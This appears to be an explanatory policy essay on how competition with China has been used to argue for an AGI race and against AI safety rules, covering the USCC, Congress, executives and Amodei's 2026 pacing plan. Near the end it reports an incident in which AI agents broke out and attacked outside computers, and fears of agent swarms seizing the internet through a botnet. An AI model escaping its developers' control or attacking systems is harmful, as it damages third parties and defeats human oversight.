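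The USCC had good evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into traditional industries. The commissioners cite an estimate that the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. They also cite a CSET study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. About 70% of the 119 were for autonomous vehicles, surveillance and reconnaissance, or maintenance and logistics.

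None of this is evidence of a race to AGI. A government can want the world's best AI industry, and drones that find their own targets, without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything. The commissioners do not discuss AGI in the chapter's 27 pages on AI. The nearest thing to a precedent is Project 596, the state programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, which they cite as an early example of Chinese "techno-nationalism". It shows that China has mounted a crash programme before, but that is not evidence that it is mounting one now.

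The evidence about the American lead also complicates a call to race. The commissioners found the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and described China as having "mixed success" in AI. Technology insiders interviewed by the New York Times in February 2024 put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI. In April, Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years. By June, though, some analysts thought two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures.

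The commissioners suggested that China's own rules were holding it back. Before releasing a chatbot, a Chinese company must go through a government security review and test the model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to show that its answers are "safe". It must also submit thousands of questions that the model will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These are mostly censorship rules, but they slow developers down. A fair estimate of how much American safety rules would help China must account for the burden Beijing already puts on Chinese companies.

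The commissioners did not discuss loss of control either. The closest they came was to report, in a passage on military AI, that experts in both countries fear AI could speed up a crisis by encouraging hasty decisions. A short box on diplomacy lists China's part in the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, a United Nations resolution in March 2024 and talks with American officials in Geneva that May. The commissioners called this "surface-level engagement" because China had shown little willingness to limit military AI. For example, they noted that Chinese officials had not publicly answered an American call for a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Their report was current as of 11 October, too early to cover Biden and Xi's joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November.

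The commissioners recommended a race to build the technology but did not weigh the risk of catastrophe. They did not claim that catastrophe was impossible, that a Chinese lead would be worse, or that an American lead would make AI safer, and they did not ask Congress to reject any safety rule.

One argument for the project does not depend on what China is doing. The commissioners wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those with "first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power. If AGI is such a technology, it may be worth building first even if Beijing has no plan to build it. Companies competing to make the best general-purpose model might also reach AGI without a government plan. But this argument requires evidence that AGI would give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, and the chapter's account of AI includes none.

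### Helberg's defence and Lovely's criticism

Helberg defended the recommendation to Reuters by saying that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the United States had to take this extremely seriously. He added that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

At the time, Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the American military and intelligence agencies. A large federal programme of AI contracts could well have benefited the company. This is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond Helberg's word, but it does not show he was wrong. Eleven other commissioners also approved the report. Trump later made Helberg an under secretary of state.

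The journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique the day the report came out. He objected mainly that the 793-page report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The chapter's account of AI supports his objection.

Lovely also argued that the 2017 plan describes ordinary industrial growth. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry in 2030, about $138 billion at the exchange rate the commissioners use. Lovely compared this with a forecast of $827 billion for the world AI market that year. A government that expected machines to take over most intellectual work by 2030 would presumably have set a higher target.

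Lovely then listed mistakes that made him doubt whether anyone with technical knowledge had read the draft. Three of them are in the chapter. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. They write that generative models "transmit algorithms into text", which makes little sense, and they call OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". Lovely also made errors. He wrote that "ChatGPT-3" appears several times, but it appears once in the pages on AI. He said the whole report has 344 endnotes, but this chapter alone has more than 560. The commissioners did cite many sources, but they cited them for claims about chips, data centres and robots.

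One reader objected that people can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would change the world, and that a plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately want today. Both points are fair, and the second weakens Lovely's argument from the plan's targets. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was itself fairly convincing evidence that there was none. That goes too far, because the USCC receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex, so it may have had evidence it could not publish. Helberg could have said so without revealing any details, but he did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

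### The atomic bomb as a model

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme, run by the US Army from 1942, to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. At its peak it employed more than 100,000 people, and it cost about $2 billion at the time. Private companies did much of the work, including DuPont, which built the reactors that made plutonium. The commission's plan to contract with private companies resembles the Manhattan Project in this respect.

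The Americans had good reason to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never built the factories needed to make one. The Americans did not know this, so they sent an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its scientists found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

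This history partly supports the commissioners. A government that waits for proof that its rival is racing may act too late, and the decision to build the bomb was reasonable even though the fear behind it proved mistaken. But the wartime government also made a serious effort to find out whether its rival was racing, and the commission's AGI recommendation did not include one.

The Manhattan Project continued after the Strasbourg discovery, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that the Germans had given up. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. This is a discouraging precedent for the safe-leader form of the competition argument, which depends on the leader slowing down once it is comfortably ahead. The American monopoly also lasted only until 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the project,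 tested its own bomb.

AGI also differs from the bomb in ways that make the comparison misleading. Experts may argue for years about whether a system counts as AGI, whereas in 1945 everyone could see whether the bomb worked. The country that built the bomb first controlled it, because a bomb does nothing until someone uses it. A country that built AGI first might be unable to control it, and would then have gained nothing by winning the race.

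Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion could destroy the world by igniting the atmosphere, so they calculated whether it could and concluded that it was practically impossible. Nobody knows how to do a comparable calculation for AGI.

Secrecy would also be harder to keep. Companies already sell access to frontier models around the world, and the USCC itself complained that open models let Chinese companies build on American technology.

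Lovely preferred to compare the commission's claim with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. By Lovely's account, new intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four and the Americans had dozens, but by then the claim had helped to justify a large military build-up. This comparison is a better guide to the danger of racing on weak evidence, though an imperfect one, since the Soviet Union later built an enormous arsenal and some would say the early warnings were merely premature. Others think the American build-up helped to cause the Soviet one, and some critics of an AGI project likewise argue that the project would defeat its own purpose.

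### What followed

Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (February 2025) described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI. Even so, Congress does not appear to have created the programme the commission recommended. Instead, it used its defence authorisation act for 2026 to require the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including the possibility of AGI and the risks it would bring.

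The closest thing to the commission's proposal is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, several of which date from the Manhattan Project. The department is to train AI models on the data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. Private companies can take part.

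Trump's Genesis Mission order also describes a race for dominance in AI, but its goal is faster scientific research. It does not set out to build AGI, give AI equipment a DX rating or create the long contracts the commissioners wanted, and it depends on funding from Congress. The two plans mainly share a reference to the Manhattan Project and a reliance on cooperation between government and companies. The Genesis Mission would be worth having even if China were not racing, since better research on fusion or medicines is useful regardless. That is much harder to say of a dangerous project whose main justification is building AGI before China does.

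The commission gave AGI less prominence in 2025. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* describes ten key recommendations, among them a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 but not an AGI project. One of the ten, on the technology race with China, including AI, is in a classified annex, so the commission may have recommended an AGI project again in secret.

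The commissioners still cared about AI. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes their warning that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy". But none of the six hearings listed in USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) had AI in its title. A change of membership does not easily explain the shift in emphasis, because Kuiken and Randall Schriver, the two commissioners Axios interviewed about the AGI proposal, were leading the USCC by October 2026.

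A commission working group took a different view of Chinese strategy in USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), which repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about factories. China's open models need less computing power to run, so manufacturers can use them widely, and each use produces industrial data that other countries do not have. The paper warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if the United States successfully limited its access to training chips. If that is right, an American AGI project would not counter the advantage China is pursuing unless AGI arrived soon enough to make industrial data unimportant.

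The commission's next annual report is dated 18 November 2026, and USCC's *Research* lists "the AI tech stack" (the layers of hardware and software AI runs on) among its topics. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports the commission's findings that China's military is seeking Nvidia's best chips and that Chinese companies have used such chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* concentrates on Chinese cyber operations, influence campaigns and military pressure on Taiwan. Neither article mentions a renewed call for an AGI project, but this is weak evidence that the commissioners dropped the idea, because reporters leave out most of a 705-page document.

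According to UA.News, the commissioners still found a significant gap in computing power between the United States and China, and attributed it mainly to American export controls. If they are right, closing the loopholes in those controls would protect much of the American lead without an AGI project.

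## How have legislators used the argument against AI rules?

The USCC recommended a race to AGI but did not ask Congress to reject any safety rule. Some legislators have gone further and cited competition with China as a reason to oppose particular bills. Only some of those bills dealt with AI catastrophic risk, while others dealt with biased algorithms, children's safety or data centres. A legislator who opposes a law on biased hiring software for fear of China is not setting aside catastrophic risk, because that law would not prevent a loss of control of AI.

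### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to disclose how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. It would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harms and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Both chambers of the legislature passed the bill easily.

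Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, opposed California's AI bill in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reports their reasons, none of which depends on China. They thought methods for measuring and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They also objected that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring existing harms such as deepfakes, and that it would hurt open-source software and California's economy.

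A second letter, which Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) sent to the speaker of the California Assembly four days later, does mention China. In the closing paragraph they wrote that the United States led China in AI, that this lead was "by no means guaranteed", and that great care was needed to avoid damaging American innovation. They did not estimate the size of the lead or how much the bill would reduce it.

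Their main objections did not depend on competition with China. They argued that the tests the bill relied on were underdeveloped, that Congress should regulate AI rather than a state, and that Californians would still download open models released in other states. To keep people from using AI to build biological or nuclear weapons, they wanted federal controls on the physical tools. Those controls are a real alternative for weapons, but they would do nothing about a system that escaped its developers' control. The legislators did support some rules on catastrophic risk, namely the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements.

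Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. After the veto, Lofgren again called for federal rules based on empirical data, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Opponents of the bill had cited competition with China, but there is no sign that this argument decided the outcome.

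### The Senate hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where competition with China was a main theme from the start. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) describes the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

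"America has to beat China in the AI race," Cruz said in his opening statement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, official transcript, 2025). He said the country had to choose between its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe".

Cruz cited the history of the internet as evidence. Congress regulated it lightly in the 1990s, while European governments imposed heavier rules. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, but the American one was now more than 50% larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale oil and gas. This is weak support for his conclusion, because shale has nothing to do with technology regulation and most of the gap opened before Europe had an AI law. We also learn little from the comparison about China, which Cruz fears as a rival even though its government reviews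 chatbots before release.

Cruz applied the argument to very mild measures. He criticised President Biden's executive order for laying the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications, which could help to prevent a catastrophe. He also attacked tests for discrimination by AI, which have a different purpose, and called official guidance on good practice "something out of Orwell". He said the United States could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation. He gave no estimate of the delay that any of these measures would cause. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that he seemed to oppose even testing regimes and had called standards a "code word for regulation".

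The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, shared his goal. "I am all for winning," she said. But she wanted more money for research, more electricity, and technical standards from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She saw standards as part of winning because they would help spread American technology. She warned that if the United States moved too slowly, it would face "another Huawei", meaning a Chinese supplier that other countries adopt and later regret.

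Cruz asked all four witnesses what would happen if the United States adopted a "heavy-handed" European approach, either nationally or state by state. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* quotes him as saying that all four agreed it would be "disastrous". The web address of his press release, listed in Tiber Creek Group's (2025) summary of the hearing, contains the stronger claim that Europe's approach would cause China to win.

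Hardly anyone would defend "heavy-handed" regulation, so we can infer little about any particular rule from the witnesses' agreement. Altman was more specific. He called a requirement that the government approve models before release "disastrous", according to a news article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. In 2023 he had urged Congress to license advanced AI systems. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also saw a notable shift in his stance.

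Altman linked his new position to China. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he thought American models were the best in the world, but by "not a huge amount of time". He said that staying ahead required "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". This is close to the full competition argument, because he claimed both that the lead was thin and that a rule could delay American releases. But prior approval is one of the most demanding safety rules proposed, and an objection to it does not necessarily apply to audits or disclosure.

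Cantwell then asked whether the industry needed NIST to help develop standards, something Cruz considered regulation in disguise. Three of the four witnesses, Su, Intrator and Smith, said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Altman, the fourth, said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Much of what the witnesses requested had little to do with safety rules. In his written testimony, Smith asked for faster permits for power lines and data centres and more federal money for basic research. He estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians within a decade. He told the senators that the race with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. If he is right, delaying a new model by a few weeks matters less than whether foreign customers trust American products, and good safety rules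 might increase that trust.

### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Cruz used the hearing to announce a bill, which he introduced in September 2025 as the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while the government watches the results. Britain set one up for financial technology in 2016. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* and Cruz's op-ed *Will AI’s Future be American?* describe how the act would work.

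1. A company that develops or uses AI identifies a federal regulation that obstructs its work and applies for a waiver or modification.
2. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinates the review among the agencies responsible.
3. If the government agrees, it grants the waiver for two years in a written agreement.
4. The company must still reduce risks to health and consumers, and it must report benefits and unexpected incidents.
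5. Congress receives regular reports on which rules agencies waive or modify most often, and can decide whether to make the changes permanent.

Cruz justified the SANDBOX Act by warning that a Chinese victory could bring a world order "built on surveillance and coercion". As an example of an obstructive rule, he said that rigid regulations on electronic medical records kept researchers from developing or using AI tools that could save lives. Waiving such a rule might endanger patients' privacy, but it would have no obvious bearing on catastrophic risk. MeriTalk reported that autumn that no federal regulations governed AI development, so the bill had little to waive that would affect such risk. The bill would matter more for that risk if Congress later passed safety rules and allowed agencies to waive them. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

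Cruz cites competition with China against some technology rules but supports others. At two conferences that September, he said of the contest with China, "We cannot lose that race." The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* records that he also promoted the Take It Down Act, a law he wrote with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes when a victim notifies them. He wanted to bar children under 13 from social media, too. These rules also impose costs on companies, and Cruz evidently thinks the protection is worth the cost. One can fairly ask him to weigh protection against cost for a rule to prevent an AI catastrophe as well.

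### The ten-year state-law moratorium

The argument's largest test in Congress came in the summer of 2025. The House had passed President Trump's "big, beautiful bill", a package of tax and spending measures, with a provision that barred states from regulating AI models for ten years. The provision would have blocked laws like SB 1047, as well as many state laws on matters such as deepfakes and discrimination.

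House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the provision on national security grounds. On 4 June he said that "deep blue states" might smother AI with regulation, which could leave the country "in a compromised position against our enemies, China and others". *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) also reports him as saying that some of the analysis supporting this view was classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check which state laws the analysis covered or how much delay it predicted they would cause.

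Johnson's case combines two complaints, that fifty different sets of rules may be expensive to follow and that strict rules may be expensive even if there is only one set. A single federal law, even a strict one, would resolve the first. The moratorium would have stopped the states before Congress had written one, though Johnson said that Congress would regulate AI and that states could still apply their criminal and general laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, would not "destroy federalism" in return for a promise of federal rules she had not seen. She also pointed out that AI's own creators did not know whether it would kill everyone.

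At the May hearing, Cruz had cited a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a precedent for overriding the states, and he said Congress had passed it for ten years. The 1998 law lasted three years, and Congress later extended it. It also concerned taxes, so if it had been a mistake, the states would have lost revenue rather than protection from a dangerous product.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI moratorium. This is the clearest vote on record in which competition with China was a main argument for the losing side. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because senators often join the winning side once a provision is sure to fail. The House's earlier vote to pass the moratorium is no better evidence of whether the argument persuaded people, since the same bill contained tax cuts and border funding that Republicans wanted anyway.

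*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a renewed effort by Republican leaders in November. MeriTalk reports that Majority Leader Steve Scalise was considering adding the measure to the annual defence authorisation bill. Trump supported him, writing that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He also complained that some states were promoting "Woke AI", an objection that would apply even if China were far behind.

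Democratic senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged their colleagues to oppose any defence bill that contained the moratorium. More than 280 state lawmakers, including some Republicans, wrote to Congress to oppose it. That year, 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 AI laws. The moratorium again failed to become law. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

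### Where pre-emption stands in December 2026

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that no statute had done this for AI in general by the end of November 2026. The administration had relied instead on the executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws already conflict with federal rules. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws.

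The national AI framework, published on 20 March 2026, called for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". House Republican leaders promised to act on it to "beat China in the global AI race", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026).

Johnson developed the theme four days later at the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives and politicians. He said America would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a patriotic partner, and he promised to "regulate only where we must". He mentioned rivals and adversaries but did not name China (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). He described a single national framework to protect children, communities and creators, but said nothing about catastrophe.

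In the same speech he asked companies to build in the United States and employ Americans, even if this meant "some minor constraints relative to competitors in foreign countries". He considered a little friction from high standards part of doing business in America. If companies can accept constraints for the sake of American jobs, anyone who argues that the race leaves no room for constraints has to explain why companies cannot accept similar ones to prevent a disaster.

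Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices.

The other bill, Utah's HB 286, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. Sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, it would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the White House with helping to stop it. This may be the best example of federal opposition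 defeating a safety bill, but the reported part of the letter does not mention China.

Congress has moved towards a compromise. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). In exchange, it would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports.

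Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that they would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she would also add audits for AI systems that help build new AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

At a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. His main argument for a national standard was that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. His group puts the federal savings from pre-emption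 at about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Neither the argument about conflicting rules nor the savings estimate relies on competition with China.

Competition with China was a more successful argument for chip restrictions than against AI rules. Late in 2026, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported using the next defence bill to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Like Biden's export controls, this did not require giving up a safety rule, which may be why the two parties found it easier to agree.

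### A halt to data centres

Some Democrats also use the argument. Representative Sam Liccardo of California wrote in February 2026 that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century". His op-ed, *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. He discussed lost jobs and rising electricity bills but not catastrophic risk, and he proposed tax credits for training workers and faster permits for data centres that protected local electricity customers.

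The argument is stronger against a halt to data centre construction than against a disclosure rule, because computing power is the main American advantage and data centres provide it. But "will ensure" is too strong, because existing data centres would keep running during a short halt. Liccardo did not estimate how long a halt would have to last before China caught up.

### A halt to AI development

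Johnson made his most direct use of the argument in September 2026, after leading AI executives called for a slower pace. On CNN on 13 September, he said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" on AI development because "China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) presents this as a warning against regulating AI development in general, but the quoted words concern a moratorium.

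Two days later Johnson told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", which would have "serious national security implications for every American family". He said AI companies that wanted to slow down should do so without waiting for the government to tell them. But he also said, "I think you need independent auditors," and called for transparency from developers. It is unclear from these remarks, reported in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), whether he wanted the audits to be compulsory.

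He cited China as a reason to oppose a pause in AI development, where the argument is strongest, but not as a reason to oppose audits, which are central to the FRONTIER Act. His position had softened since 2025, when he cited China to defend a provision that would have stopped states from requiring audits. He also rejected a transnational agency for AI, but he expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another".

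The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, so Johnson could keep a pause from coming to a vote even if his statements didn't change any other member's vote. Jeffries is set to take over that power in January 2027.

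## What have AI company executives said?

When Johnson rejected a moratorium, he was partly responding to AI executives who wanted to slow down. For years, technology executives had more often warned Washington that restraint would help China. *Regulate or Compete?* recounts how opponents of privacy rules and of breaking up the biggest technology companies made the same argument. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta (then Facebook), was prepared to make it at a Senate hearing in April 2018. A press photographer captured his notes, which suggested answering a question about breaking up the company by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

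In April 2023, Eric Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed the six-month AI pause proposed in the open letter "because it will simply benefit China". He wanted the industry's leaders to agree on safeguards instead. China could benefit from a pause without taking the lead, though. Schmidt later became more worried about racing itself and joined Hendrycks and Wang in warning about a "Better dead than Red" attitude to AI.

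### The filings of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered. OpenAI and Google both replied on 13 March, asking for relief from safety rules and for other things as well.

OpenAI wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked the federal government to shield AI companies from the hundreds of AI bills then pending in state legislatures. In return, companies would voluntarily cooperate with federal officials on national security. OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its freedom to train models on copyrighted works without permission. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not.

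The copyright claim is the weaker of the two. A company that has to pay for books can still train on them, so the rule adds expense more than delay. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for copying pirated books, and a year later it was arguably the leading AI company. A copyright rule also does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Pre-emption matters more to catastrophic risk because it could override state laws on the subject, such as SB 53, the frontier AI safety law California enacted in September 2025.

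Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and for copyright exceptions that would let it train on publicly available material. It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and too little to how bad regulation harms national competitiveness. But it wanted export controls that placed less of a burden on American cloud companies, including Google itself.

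The administration took up much of this. The plan it published that July steered federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Trump said on the day of its release that AI companies could not succeed if they had to pay for every book and article, and that China did not make its companies do so. By then, Altman had also told the Senate that he opposed requiring prior approval of new models.

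Zuckerberg returned to the theme in *The Future Is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote him on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The phrase does not by itself rule out any safety measure, and it is somewhat at odds with Meta's history of releasing models that anyone, including developers in China, can download.

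### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

A month later, Dario Amodei used competition with China quite differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for pacing, which means slowing but not stopping the growth of AI capabilities to gain time for safety work.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked outside computers. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He sees unreleased models, and outsiders cannot easily check his forecast.

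Amodei also saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023. He thought developers would not have known what to do with the time, an objection unrelated to China. The models of 2023 could do little to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

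His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever other companies did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, so this step needs the government's help.
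3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition in the last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. An intermediate level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

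### How the lead limits the slowdown

China matters to the plan mainly because it limits the second step, pacing among democracies. Amodei wrote that this pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

The size of the lead therefore determines how much extra time American companies can gain by slowing down before China catches up. Suppose the lead is nine months, both countries have been advancing at the same rate, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese ones carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. In that time the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so they have gained nine extra months for safety work. At three-quarters speed the lead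 lasts three years, but the gain is still nine months. In general, if the lead is *m* months and American companies work at a fraction *f* of their former speed, the lead lasts *m* / (1 − *f*) months and they gain *m* extra months. This assumes that Chinese companies would not slow down too, although some of their progress comes from copying American models.

In his November sequel, Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He hopes for a year or two, so any additional time would have to come from a longer lead or from a Chinese agreement to slow down as well.

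This is why he also wants to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he asked for tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which lets China gain part of each American advance. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder.

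Amodei had defended export controls long before he called for pacing. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he wrote that the controls serve to keep democracies "at the forefront of AI development". They now have a second purpose, which is to give American companies enough of a lead to slow down without falling behind.

Amodei shares most of the officials' premises. He agrees that China will not hold back unless someone persuades it to, that the American lead is modest, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, citing Bessent on the last point. But Trump and Johnson conclude that the United States must not give up any of its lead, while Amodei concludes that it can give up some for safety. Aschenbrenner had proposed to "cash in" part of the lead when the danger was greatest, and Amodei thinks that time has come.

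The difference would disappear if China caught up, because Amodei's rule would then allow democracies to slow down only by agreement with China. Applying the rule also requires knowing how large the lead is. If estimates range from six to 12 months, a cautious government would have to stop slowing down after six.

### Who agreed

Within two days, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman said, adding that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their support for the larger plan was less definite. Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI* describes the three men as backing "broader caution", and none of them could commit rivals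 or governments to the other two steps.

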